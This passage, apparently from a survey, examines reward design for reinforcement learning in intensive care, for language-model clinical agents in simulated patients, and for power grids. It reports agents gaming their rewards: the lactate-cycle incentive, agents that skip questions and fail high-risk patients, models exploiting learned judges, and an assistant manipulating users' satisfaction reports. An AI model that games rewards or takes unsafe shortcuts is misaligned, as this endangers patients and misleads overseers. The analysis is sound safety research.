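Patients enter intensive care already ill, so this is a reach task that starts far from the goal. But every record ends in survival or death, and 87% of the patients in Raghu and colleagues' data survived, so the sparse reward isn't hard to find. The records may still lack the most important successes. If no doctor tried the treatment that would have saved a certain kind of patient, the records contain no example of it, and more training can't add one.

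### One patient under two rewards

The simplest reward depends only on the outcome. As Riachi and colleagues describe, an influential 2018 sepsis study by Komorowski and others used a reward of +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards.

Raghu and colleagues added a reward at each step for changes in two measures of illness. The SOFA score rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, so it runs from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen. The reward for an ordinary step is

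r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The function tanh maps any change to a value between −1 and 1, so lactate adds or subtracts at most 2 points. The last step gives +15 for survival or −15 for death. The table shows both rewards for an invented patient.

| Step | SOFA | Lactate (mmol/L) | Outcome reward | SOFA–lactate reward |
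|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 → 8 | 4.0 → 3.0 | 0 | −0.025 + 1.523 = 1.50 |
| 2 | 8 → 6 | 3.0 → 2.5 | 0 | 0.250 + 0.924 = 1.17 |
| 3 | 6 → 9 | 2.5 → 2.7 | 0 | −0.375 − 0.395 = −0.77 |
| End, if the patient survives | | | +100 | +15 |
| End, if the patient dies | | | −100 | −15 |

Without discounting, the outcome reward gives all three treatment decisions the same return, although the patient improved after the first two and got worse after the third. The SOFA–lactate reward distinguishes between them immediately, but its weights are odd. The reward for a fall of 1 in lactate equals that for a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half the scale. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of constants and wanted to keep the intermediate rewards small relative to the final one.

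*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still uses all of these constants and adds a penalty of 10 for breaking treatment guidelines. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same formula with weights set by clinicians.

### How much noise a survival reward carries

A patient's survival depends on how sick they are as well as how well they are treated. Suppose one treatment raises survival from 87% to 89%. A trial would need about 4,100 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Raghu and colleagues' 17,898 patients are spread over 25 treatment combinations, many stages of illness and up to 18 steps. Q-learning pools information from similar states, so the trial figure isn't a strict limit, but it indicates the scale of the problem. Nanayakkara (2022) points out that sparse rewards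 need more data, while the data in medical applications are fixed.

Riachi and colleagues note that the outcome reward is simpler and less prone to misspecification, but it leaves out disability, length of stay and the burden of treatment. The designer also has to choose the period over which deaths count. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, counted only deaths before discharge from intensive care, because the agent has no control over what happens afterwards. Under this rule, a patient whom the policy discharges too early and who dies a week later counts as a success.

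### Treating the number instead of the patient

Intermediate rewards can favor changes in a measurement that don't help the patient, and the lactate term has this flaw. If lactate rises by 4 in one step, the penalty is just under 2. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the agent gains 4 × 1.52 = 6.1. Lactate is back where it began, but the agent has gained about 4 points overall. Survival is worth 30 points more than death, so one such cycle could outweigh a 13-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. Doctors' records may contain no treatment that produces the cycle at will, but the formula still rewards it. A potential-based reward would remove this incentive because its gains and losses cancel.

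SOFA has a different problem, because its cardiovascular score depends on the vasopressor dose as well as on blood pressure. A patient with low blood pressure scores 1 point, and the same patient on a small dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, scores 3. Starting the drug therefore immediately lowers the agent's reward by 0.25 points, even if it was the right decision. A reward for keeping blood pressure in a target range has the opposite bias, as Xu and colleagues warn, since it encourages the agent to give any drug that moves the reading.

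Rewarding low SOFA scores can also mislead an agent about the sickest patients. Riachi and colleagues discuss an early policy that advised less aggressive treatment for severe sepsis. Its designers blamed a shortage of severe cases. Gottesman and others suggested instead that, because doctors nearly always treated such patients aggressively, the training data linked aggressive treatment with high, penalised scores and had no records of what happens when such patients go untreated.

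The timing of the reward also matters in ventilation. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) rewards ventilator-free days, the days a patient spends alive and off the machine. When this reward came only at the end, giving it a large weight made it overwhelm the short-term rewards. With a small weight, it had little effect on early decisions unless the discount factor was high, and a high discount factor makes value estimates noisier. The study therefore spread the reward over every step.

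Giving the final reward at every step usually favors longer episodes. The number of ventilator-free days falls as ventilation continues, which limits this effect but doesn't necessarily remove it. In a simple version that gives the final number of ventilator-free days out of 28 as the reward for each day of ventilation, five days of ventilation give 5 × 23 = 115 points and ten days give 10 × 18 = 180.

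One safeguard is to keep some measurements out of the reward. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis simulator built from patient records. The reward combines a SOFA-like score with a penalty for vasopressor use, and lactate serves as a separate measure of safety.

### Predicted mortality as a reward

Peng and colleagues replaced these scores with a single estimate of risk. They trained a neural network to predict from a patient's current measurements whether the patient would die. It was right 73.1% of the time on test data. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death, where p is the predicted probability:

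r = log[p / (1 − p)] before the step − log[p / (1 − p)] after it

If the predicted risk falls from 20% to 10%, the agent receives a reward of 0.81. If the risk returns to 20%, the agent loses the same amount, so it gains nothing from the cycle apart from the effect of discounting. The designer also doesn't have to decide how many SOFA points a change in lactate is worth.

But the prediction depends on how doctors treated the patients in the records. Riachi and colleagues describe a well-known model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without. Doctors gave asthmatic patients more intensive care, so more of them survived. A treatment agent trained with such a predictor would earn a reward for reaching a state that is safe only because doctors respond with intensive care, even if the agent's own policy was to do nothing next.

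Peng and colleagues had a practical reason for their choice. They explain that they could not evaluate policies reliably using mortality itself.

### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Since researchers can't try a learned policy on patients, they estimate how well it would have done. This is off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance weighting, gives most weight to past patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to repeat. A patient's weight is a product over all the steps of the stay:

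w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_doctors(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_doctors(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The table shows a deterministic new policy and three invented patients with two decisions each.

| Patient | Probability that doctors choose the recorded treatments | Does the new policy agree? | Weight | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, then 50% | Both times | 2 × 2 = 4 | +100 |
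| B | 100%, then 100% | Both times | 1 | −100 |
| C | 50%, then 50% | Only once | 0 | +100 |

The basic method divides the weighted total by the number of patients, which gives (400 − 100) / 3 = 100. This would mean that nobody dies under the new policy, although patient B received the treatment it recommends and died. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead and gives 300 / 5 = 60, or 80% survival. This estimate is slightly biased but much less erratic. Patient A still dominates the result. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is 25 / 17, so the three patients provide about as much information as 1.5 equally weighted patients.

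Longer stays make this much worse. If a policy agrees with the doctors at half of the steps, independently each time, it will agree throughout an 18-step stay for only one patient in 262,144. Raghu and colleagues ran into this problem. Their policy was deterministic, so a single disagreement reduced the importance weights to zero, and their estimates often relied on their own model's value predictions. Peng and colleagues used policies that spread probability over several actions. For their main policy, 90% of the weights were above zero, but a few were at least a hundred times as large as typical ones.

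The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Riachi and colleagues describe a test by Oberst and Sontag, who built a simple sepsis simulator and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. In one case, the learned policy stopped treatment because all the visible signs were normal, although the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Off-policy evaluation rated the policy highly, but the policy did badly when the researchers ran it in the simulator, a check that nobody can do with real patients.

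In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) show that a policy's apparent advantage over doctors can depend heavily on how returns are estimated. They trained a ventilation policy with an outcome reward on 11,943 recorded periods of ventilation, and estimated a return of 83.3 for the policy and 51.1 for doctors, using a learned model for the doctors' figure. On the test data, their best policy scored 41 points above the model's estimate for doctors, but only 21 above the doctors' observed results. For two patients who had died, they report returns of +96 and +98 under the policy. On a scale from −100 to +100, these returns mean almost certain survival under treatment that neither patient received.

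Better estimates would not settle which reward is best for patients, because each estimate measures return under one particular reward and so favours policies trained on that reward. For example, *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) trains policies to minimise the next SOFA score and ranks them by that score, with no term for death. Its discount factor is 0.7, so a reward 16 steps ahead is weighted at about 0.3% of its full value. Researchers could instead score every policy on survival, but the estimates would again be noisy.

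### Studies that compare rewards

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) tested whether policies still looked good when the reward changed. They used records from 1,118 admissions of ventilated Covid-19 patients in the Netherlands. Their reward had an intermediate part, based on how well the lungs exchanged gases, and a final part, based on death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. They trained 69,120 models, using six relative weights for the two parts, from 0.25 to 8, and derived two policies from each model.

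Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in the first evaluation. Roggeveen and colleagues then scored these under the other weightings, and 44% did poorly. A policy's apparent success often depended on the weights used to judge it. The result doesn't show which weights were best for patients. The researchers also varied the network and training settings and included no policy trained on outcomes alone. With so many policies and only about 335 test admissions, some would have passed by luck. One model had excellent scores but was strongly biased against one combination of pressure and oxygen, and the researchers noticed the bias only when they inspected the model's estimates.

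*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* found that policies trained to treat sepsis could change significantly with the reward, the length of a time step, the input measurements or just the random seed.

Xu and colleagues made the comparison more direct by using one learning algorithm for all the rewards within each task. Their system, medR, has a language model choose important measurements and write the reward as code:

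r = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

The potential Φ is higher when measurements are near healthy values. Older readings count for less, and the whole potential decays with time. C penalizes larger doses. The researchers generated several candidate reward functions and picked one by how well its total reward correlated with survival and stable organ function, with recent measurements, and with improvement for the dose given.

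The table compares medR with an outcome reward of ±100, a process reward based on measurements, and a combination of the two. It gives importance-weighted scores for 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on kidney replacement therapy. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Kidney replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Outcome reward | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
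| Process reward | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Combined reward | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR (with GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The outcome reward did worst of the four in sepsis and ventilation. In kidney replacement it came second, but the confidence intervals are so wide that the order means little. To put all the policies on one scale, Xu and colleagues scored them with a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. This avoids using any of the competing rewards directly, but the DeepSeek-R1 reward scores step-by-step changes in measurements, so it is likely to favour policies trained on similar changes. The results therefore can't show that the outcome reward would lead to more deaths.

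medR's use of potentials also offers less protection than it seems to. The shaping theorem preserves the best policy of an underlying reward, and Xu and colleagues deliberately left survival out. With matching discount factors, the sum telescopes, and an episode of T steps returns

γᵀΦ(final state, T) − Φ(first state, 0) − discounted treatment costs

Xu and colleagues say that the decay forces the agent to stabilise patients early. By this sum, early stabilisation increases the total reward only if it ends the episode sooner, improves the final state or reduces treatment. An episode can also end sooner because the patient dies. Xu and colleagues' sample sepsis reward uses hourly steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and a potential that halves every 48 hours. A patient who dies after 12 hours with a health score of 0.3 contributes 0.3 × 0.89 × 0.84 = 0.22, while one who is alive after 72 hours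 with a score of 0.8 contributes 0.8 × 0.49 × 0.35 = 0.14.

This ranking is probably unusual among the recorded patients, because the total sepsis reward had a correlation of 0.68 with the measure of survival and stable organ function. But a learned policy can depart from the usual pattern. Adding a penalty for death would be a simple correction.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, isolated the effect of the reward most clearly. They compared four rewards, training every policy with the same algorithm, network and settings. Their data came from 25,370 intensive-care stays, split into training and test sets. The first reward used only survival, the second combined survival with SOFA and lactate, and the third combined survival with a general early-warning score. For the fourth, a language model read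 each patient's discharge summary and rated the patient's course from 1 to 5, and a neural network learned a step-by-step reward that reproduced the order of these ratings. On 150 summaries, the language model agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another.

Tan and colleagues call it "ill-posed" to compare policies with different rewards by off-policy evaluation. They instead measured how far each patient's treatment differed from a policy's advice, and whether larger differences went with worse outcomes after adjusting for age, initial severity and other factors. One standard deviation more disagreement was associated with about 1.65 times the odds of death for both the survival-only and SOFA–lactate policies, so adding SOFA and lactate to the reward made no visible difference to the mortality result. The odds ratio for the discharge-summary policy was 1.62.

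The discharge-summary policy had the strongest link with recovery. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement with this policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week. The early-warning reward was also dense but had weaker links with recovery, so Tan and colleagues conclude that density alone doesn't explain the result. The policies ranked in the same order among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though the effects were smaller.

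Tan and colleagues stress that these links are associations, and this kind of comparison can mislead. Riachi and colleagues explain that mortality often rises as doctors' doses move further from a policy's, but that a policy of never treating anyone can produce the same curve. Doctors give large doses to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. The discharge-summary policy favours minimal treatment for milder cases, so patients who received more treatment will tend to be further from its advice. Tan and colleagues adjusted for severity at the start, but patients who got worse later could still create such a link. They included a random policy as a control, which showed only weak associations, but a no-treatment policy would have been a more demanding test.

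### The lack of trials on patients

None of these studies tested its policies on patients, and no prospective trial appears to have compared policies trained on different rewards. Prospective work is rare in the wider field too. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* cites a 2021 review in which only 18 of 494 studies of AI in intensive care were prospective. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that learning from records assumes no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", and calls for prospective evaluation with safety-focused endpoints before such systems guide treatment.

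A trial that randomly assigned patients to doctors advised by one policy or another would avoid most of the problems with old records. It would still need the same 4,100 or so patients in each group to detect a difference of two percentage points in survival between policies trained with different rewards. Comparing days free of organ support could reveal a difference with fewer patients, but the researchers would have to agree that this was the outcome that mattered.

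## Language-model agents in simulated clinics

Simulated patients let an agent try out its decisions, which hospital records don't allow. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a language model to question simulated patients and then decide on their care. They compared an outcome reward alone with an outcome reward plus a process reward, which gives credit for intermediate steps. The denser reward clearly did better in one of three tasks.

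### Three tasks with a hidden condition

Each episode begins with a short description of a patient whose true condition is hidden. At each turn, the agent either asks about one finding, which the simulator reports as present or absent, or makes a decision that ends the episode.

| Task | What the agent decides | Findings it can ask about | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication refills | Whether to approve, change, refuse or escalate a request for a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory | 12 | 5 |
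| Acute diagnosis | How urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 |
| Dosing | Whether to give no, reduced or full treatment against blood clots, which can cause bleeding | 6 | 3 |

The outcome reward is

R = U − 0.03n

where U is the value of the decision for a patient in that condition and n is the number of questions. Murphy and Saenz set the values by hand. In one high-risk abdominal case, emergency treatment after four questions earned 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83, while admission to hospital after one question earned 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17.

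The researchers knew every probability in the simulator, so they could calculate the best possible policy exactly. In acute diagnosis, this policy asks 3.9 questions on average. They counted an attempt as a success if its reward came within 0.03 of the best policy's. They tested most agents on 60 new cases, with 12 attempts at each, and reported the share of cases with at least one success. This share can make an unreliable agent look good, because an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five has a 93% chance of at least one success in twelve.

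### How the agents learn

The agents started from MedGemma-4B, a medical language model with about four billion parameters. Murphy and Saenz trained them with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), using eight attempts at each case. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the usual formula for an attempt's advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

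Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt earns 0.83 and the other seven earn 0.17 each, the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38. This advantage applies to the whole attempt, so any useless questions in the successful one also become more likely.

The formula also explains why agents might learn to stop early. Suppose all eight attempts admit the patient, seven after two questions and one after a single question. The longer attempts each earn a reward of 0.14, and the shorter one earns 0.17. The shorter attempt again has an advantage of 2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. When all attempts at a case end in the same decision, the agent can learn only to ask fewer questions.

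The denser reward adds credit for reducing uncertainty about the patient's condition. The simulator calculates the probability of each possible condition, given the answers so far, and the entropy H of those probabilities. Entropy is zero when the condition is certain and highest when all conditions are equally likely. The credit for a question is

Φ = H before the answer − H after the answer

and the training reward is

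R = U − 0.03n + λ × (sum of the credits)

The designer chooses λ, the weight of the credit. In the dosing task, a useful question lowers entropy by about 0.33, so with λ = 0.1 it earns a credit of 0.033, slightly more than the penalty for asking it. Murphy and Saenz left the credit out when they tested the agents, so an agent couldn't score well just by collecting it.

This reward is less dense than it looks, because Murphy and Saenz added up the credits over each dialogue, so GRPO still received one number per attempt. The credits affect which attempts score above the group average, but the total doesn't identify which question helped.

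The credits also telescope, like the rewards in potential-based shaping, so they sum to the initial entropy minus the final entropy. However, the final entropy depends on what the agent asked, whereas the shaping theorem requires a final potential of zero. The credit can therefore change which policy is best, and Murphy and Saenz don't claim otherwise.

A question that reveals evidence of an emergency can even reduce the agent's reward. Suppose a patient has either an emergency or a harmless condition, and an answer raises the probability of an emergency from 10% to 50%. Entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69, so with λ = 0.2 the agent loses 0.07 in addition to the penalty for asking the question. It can recover the 0.07 by asking more questions until the diagnosis is clear, but an agent that usually stops after one question won't learn this.

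### Results in acute diagnosis

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs, except for the initial model. The rewards exclude the credit.

| Agent | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Moderate cases with a success | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.098 ± 0.037 | 38% ± 18% | 1.8 |
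| With credit (λ = 0.2) | 0.313 ± 0.024 | 0.157 ± 0.057 | 67% ± 10% | 2.1 |

Training on the outcome reward raised the agents' average performance but made them worse at high-risk cases. They asked fewer than half as many questions as the best policy did. In the abdominal case above, an agent trained this way asked one question and admitted the patient in 6 of 12 attempts.

The weights in the reward help to explain this. In that case, choosing admission instead of emergency treatment lowers the reward by 0.75, not counting the penalty for questions. If the same applied to both high-risk patients among the 60 test cases, admitting them would lower the average reward by 0.025, while asking one fewer question per patient would raise it by 0.03. In a larger test set, with 14 high-risk patients out of 200, the loss would be about 0.05. That is still less than the penalty for two questions per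 patient, though few doctors would accept such a trade.

The credit helped most clearly in the 35 moderate cases, where the share with a success rose from 38% to 67%. The gain in average reward is less certain, at about 1.3 standard errors. On high-risk cases, the credit only brought the agents back to the initial model's level, and they still asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions.

The test includes only two high-risk cases, so it can't show whether credit makes agents safer in emergencies. The initial model succeeded at least once in one of these cases. The model kept that ability in all three runs with credit and lost it in one of the three outcome-only runs, so the apparent difference in stability comes from one patient in one run.

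Murphy and Saenz also tried training the agent to gather information and to make decisions in separate phases. After 40 training steps, this agent succeeded at least once in each of the two high-risk cases, but it asked 4.4 questions per patient. The share of harmless cases with at least one success fell from 48% to 4%, because the agent kept asking questions when it should have stopped. They chose this checkpoint based on its results on the test cases. By step 60, the agent succeeded in only one of the high-risk cases and asked 5.0 questions per patient.

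The simulated patients always give clear, correct answers, and their records never conflict. No clinical experts validated the values assigned to the decisions. The study can therefore show how a reward changes an agent's questioning, but not whether any of these agents would be safe with real patients.

### Too little credit and too much

Murphy and Saenz varied the weight of the credit in the dosing task. The agent asks 2.77 questions on average under the best policy. Each row below describes a single training run.

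| Weight λ | Questions per case | Attempts with one question | Average reward | Reward on patients with high clot risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome reward) | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.446 |

With λ = 0.03, a useful question earns 0.01 in credit but incurs a penalty of 0.03, so the agent still collapses to asking one question. With λ = 0.2, the same question earns 0.066, so the agent gains net reward by asking it even if no answer would change the dose.

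The middle setting brought the number of questions close to the ideal, but the average reward was lower than the initial model's −0.022. An agent can ask the right number of questions and still choose the wrong ones or use the answers poorly. The task also leaves little room for improvement, since the best policy earns only 0.075 more than giving every patient the same dose, compared with a difference of 0.161 in acute diagnosis.

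The agents that asked the fewest questions did best on patients with a high risk of clots. Murphy and Saenz attribute this to aggressive treatment based on little information, which suits those patients but can harm patients who are likely to bleed. Anyone who judged safety by clot risk alone would have chosen the wrong agent. The test set had only six patients with a high risk of clots, so the exact figures are uncertain.

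### The initial model as a starting state

A language model can start every attempt from the same prompt, so how often it receives a sparse reward depends on how it already behaves. The initial model's success rate therefore plays the same role as the goal-hit rate in robot tasks.

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the effect in a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. They first trained it to imitate correct solutions, then used a version of GRPO with 16 attempts per puzzle. The binary reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, while the dense reward gave partial credit. In FlowFree, where the player connects coloured dots with paths that fill a grid, the model could earn partial credit for keeping the dots in place, joining them or filling squares.

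| Puzzle | Success before reinforcement learning | With the binary reward | With the dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

The binary reward worked as well as the dense one in mazes, where the model already succeeded often, but had almost no effect in FlowFree. At a 2.4% success rate, 68% of groups would contain no success if all puzzles were equally hard. The model would learn nothing from those groups, but it should still have learned something from the rest. The successes may have come mostly from a few easy puzzles, which would leave even fewer groups to learn from.

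Murphy and Saenz tested the effect of the initial model by changing the example dialogues it learned from before reinforcement learning. When they removed all high-risk examples from the diagnosis task, the model did not choose emergency treatment in any sampled attempt. Reinforcement learning then has no successful attempt to reinforce, whichever of these rewards the designer uses.

They next kept 30% of the high-risk examples. The resulting model chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts and succeeded at least once in all 14 high-risk test cases, but its average reward on these cases was still poor, at −0.285. Reinforcement learning with credit raised that reward to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases with at least one success fell from 100% to 14%. The agent avoided the worst results more often but almost stopped following the careful procedure it had sometimes used. The version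 with separate phases had at least one success in 36% of high-risk cases and did much worse on harmless ones. The initial model therefore needs to show the right behaviour at least sometimes, but that is not enough.

Training can also make a careful model less careful. In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on example dialogues, then continued training it with each reward.

| Agent | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
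|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After example dialogues | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then outcome reward with credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Training with either reward raised the average by making the agent ask fewer questions, but left it worse at high-risk cases than the original MedGemma. Credit delayed this decline, since an early version of the agent trained with it still scored 0.205 on high-risk cases when the outcome-only agent had already fallen to −0.007. Choosing an agent by average reward would have selected the one that did worst on high-risk cases, though these are single runs with seven such cases.

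### The case for rewarding only the outcome

These results leave room for disagreement about how much freedom an agent should have. An outcome reward lets the agent choose its own method, which keeps a designer's mistaken ideas about method from misleading it but also allows it to reach a correct result by an unsafe shortcut.

*DeepSeek-R1* is the strongest recent example in favour of leaving a model free to find its own way of reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and a simple output format, with no reward for particular reasoning steps. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company hypothesised that reasoning patterns defined by humans might limit what the model explores. The result shows that outcome rewards can work very well, but DeepSeek didn't train a matching model with process rewards,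 so we can't tell whether those would have done worse.

DeepSeek also avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning, because models learned to exploit such judges during large-scale training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives two more reasons the company abandoned process rewards: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested several ways of dividing solutions into steps and scoring them, on three model sizes and two datasets. None helped, and even plausible scores worked differently in algebra and in logic.

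Leaving R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages. Adding a reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the result.

### The case for rewarding the process

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives an example of an outcome reward reinforcing a faulty method. A model asked to solve 2x + 4 = 10 reasons that x must be half of 10, which is 5, then subtracts 2 and answers 3. The outcome reward depends only on the answer, which is correct.

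*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens in school mathematics. A model trained on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. But when the final answer was correct, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The human raters often disagreed, so these figures are imprecise.

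A reward model, a network trained to score solutions, removed much of the difference, even when trained only on final answers. Its scores agreed with human judgments of the steps more often than with the correctness of the answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

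In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. When it chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems from a difficult mathematics test. On recent exam questions it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. They used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so they couldn't observe the exploitation of reward models that later worried DeepSeek.

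More recent experiments did train agents with process rewards. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), data-analysis agents performed better with process rewards than with outcome rewards alone. The outcome-only agent's attempts became too similar to one another, and its reward stopped rising after 200 steps. The process reward helped exploration, which DeepSeek had feared it would hinder.

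*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports the same kind of shortcut that Murphy and Saenz found. In the study, a supervising model consults other agents for evidence before it classifies a case. An outcome reward raised its classification accuracy from 31.4% to 78.6%, but its accuracy in choosing which agents to consult fell from 18.6% to 11.4%, and its score for identifying the right evidence fell from 0.353 to 0.184. A doctor who saw only the final classifications would think the model had become much more reliable.

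### Where the two sides can agree

The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different kinds of process reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned judge, which a model can fool, from a program that checks a step against fixed rules. Murphy and Saenz's credit is the second kind, because the simulator calculates it exactly. The agent can't fool this calculation, but it still learned to ask too many questions when the credit had a high weight.

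*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which an agent that maximizes total process reward also chooses the action with the best outcome. In every situation, any action that leads to a worse outcome than the best action must also have a lower total process reward. If the rewards tie, the guarantee fails because the agent may choose either action. Potential-based shaping meets this condition, but a bonus for certainty may not.

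The choice of which steps to reward also matters. *MedAction* (2026) trained a diagnostic agent with one reward for the correct diagnosis and another for ordering suitable medical tests. A test earned credit only if the agent's leading diagnosis was no further from the truth afterward. This rule cut the share of tests followed by a worse leading diagnosis to 4.6%, from 15.2% with a simpler reward for ordering the same tests as the reference case. Even a good process reward may need to be paired with an outcome reward. *PRPO* (2026) reports that training on step scores alone can collapse when the scores fluctuate, and ties them to the final result to prevent this.

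Uesato and colleagues generally recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise. Murphy and Saenz's tasks seem to contradict this rule, because their agents learned shortcuts even though the outcome reward measures the simulated result exactly. The best policy under that reward asks plenty of questions, so the shortcuts came from training that failed to find it. The outcome reward also depends partly on method, because it includes a penalty for every question, and this penalty made stopping early attractive. Murphy and Saenz didn't test a reward for the decision alone, which would have removed the penalty but given the agent no reason to stop asking.

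In a real clinic, an agent could take a shortcut because training failed or because the shortcut is the best policy under the reward. If a refill reward counts only whether the prescription was right, and most patients have healthy kidneys, an agent loses little reward by never checking kidney function. More training would only make it skip the check more consistently. If the clinic requires the check, then the check is part of the goal, and the designer can reward a correct prescription only if the agent checked kidney function first. Murphy and Saenz suggest rewards of this kind for future work, along with credit for questions that are likely to change the decision.

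## When a result carries over to another safety-critical domain

Sparse rewards helped agents defend simulated networks, but agents trained on one failed when a robot arm had to find a one-centimetre target anywhere in its workspace. Both results can be right because the tasks differ. Before applying a finding about rewards to a new domain, a designer can compare the two tasks on five questions:

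- Do episodes begin in or near the goal? If they don't, an untrained agent may never earn a sparse reward. Bates and colleagues warn that other domains may lack this property.
- Can the designer recognise the goal state from the available data? A reward for a clean network requires knowing that the network is clean.
- Can the agent fail many times in training without doing harm?
- Do outcomes depend mainly on the agent's actions? In intensive care, survival depends heavily on how ill the patient was to begin with, which makes a survival reward noisy.
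- Are all failures about equally bad? A yes-or-no reward has the same value for a small failure as for a disaster.

A clean network is hard to recognise outside a simulator. The ground truth score that Bates and colleagues used depends on information available only in a simulator, so they recommend it for designing rewards and testing agents, but not as a signal for a defender in a real network.

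### Power grids

Running a power grid resembles network defence more closely than driving or medicine does. The grid works when the episode begins, and the agent has to keep it working. Researchers often use Grid2Op, a simulator that replays recorded supply and demand in five-minute steps. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes how the simulator disconnects a line that stays above its limit for three steps or exceeds twice that limit. The power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn until the whole grid blacks out. The agent can prevent this by switching lines on or off or by changing how they connect inside a substation.

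Most agents learn from a dense reward for spare capacity. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, list the rewards in published solutions, which usually combine a measure of line loading with a penalty for a blackout. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) calls one such measure the conventional reward. With x as a line's load divided by its limit, it adds up the following amount over all lines:

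1 − x² if x is below 1, otherwise 0

A line at half its limit adds 0.75 to the reward, and one at 90% adds 0.19. Suppose a switch brings one line down from 110% to 95% of its limit but raises three others from 40% to 50%. The first line then adds about 0.10 more and the other three add 0.27 less in total, so the reward falls even though the switch removed the only overload. The return can still be higher with the switch, because a blackout would end all later rewards, but the agent has to learn this despite the lower immediate reward.

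Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared this kind of dense reward with a sparse one. Their grid had 14 substations and 20 lines, and each scenario was 8,064 steps long, or four weeks. The table gives the average number of steps survived at the best point in training, over four runs for each reward.

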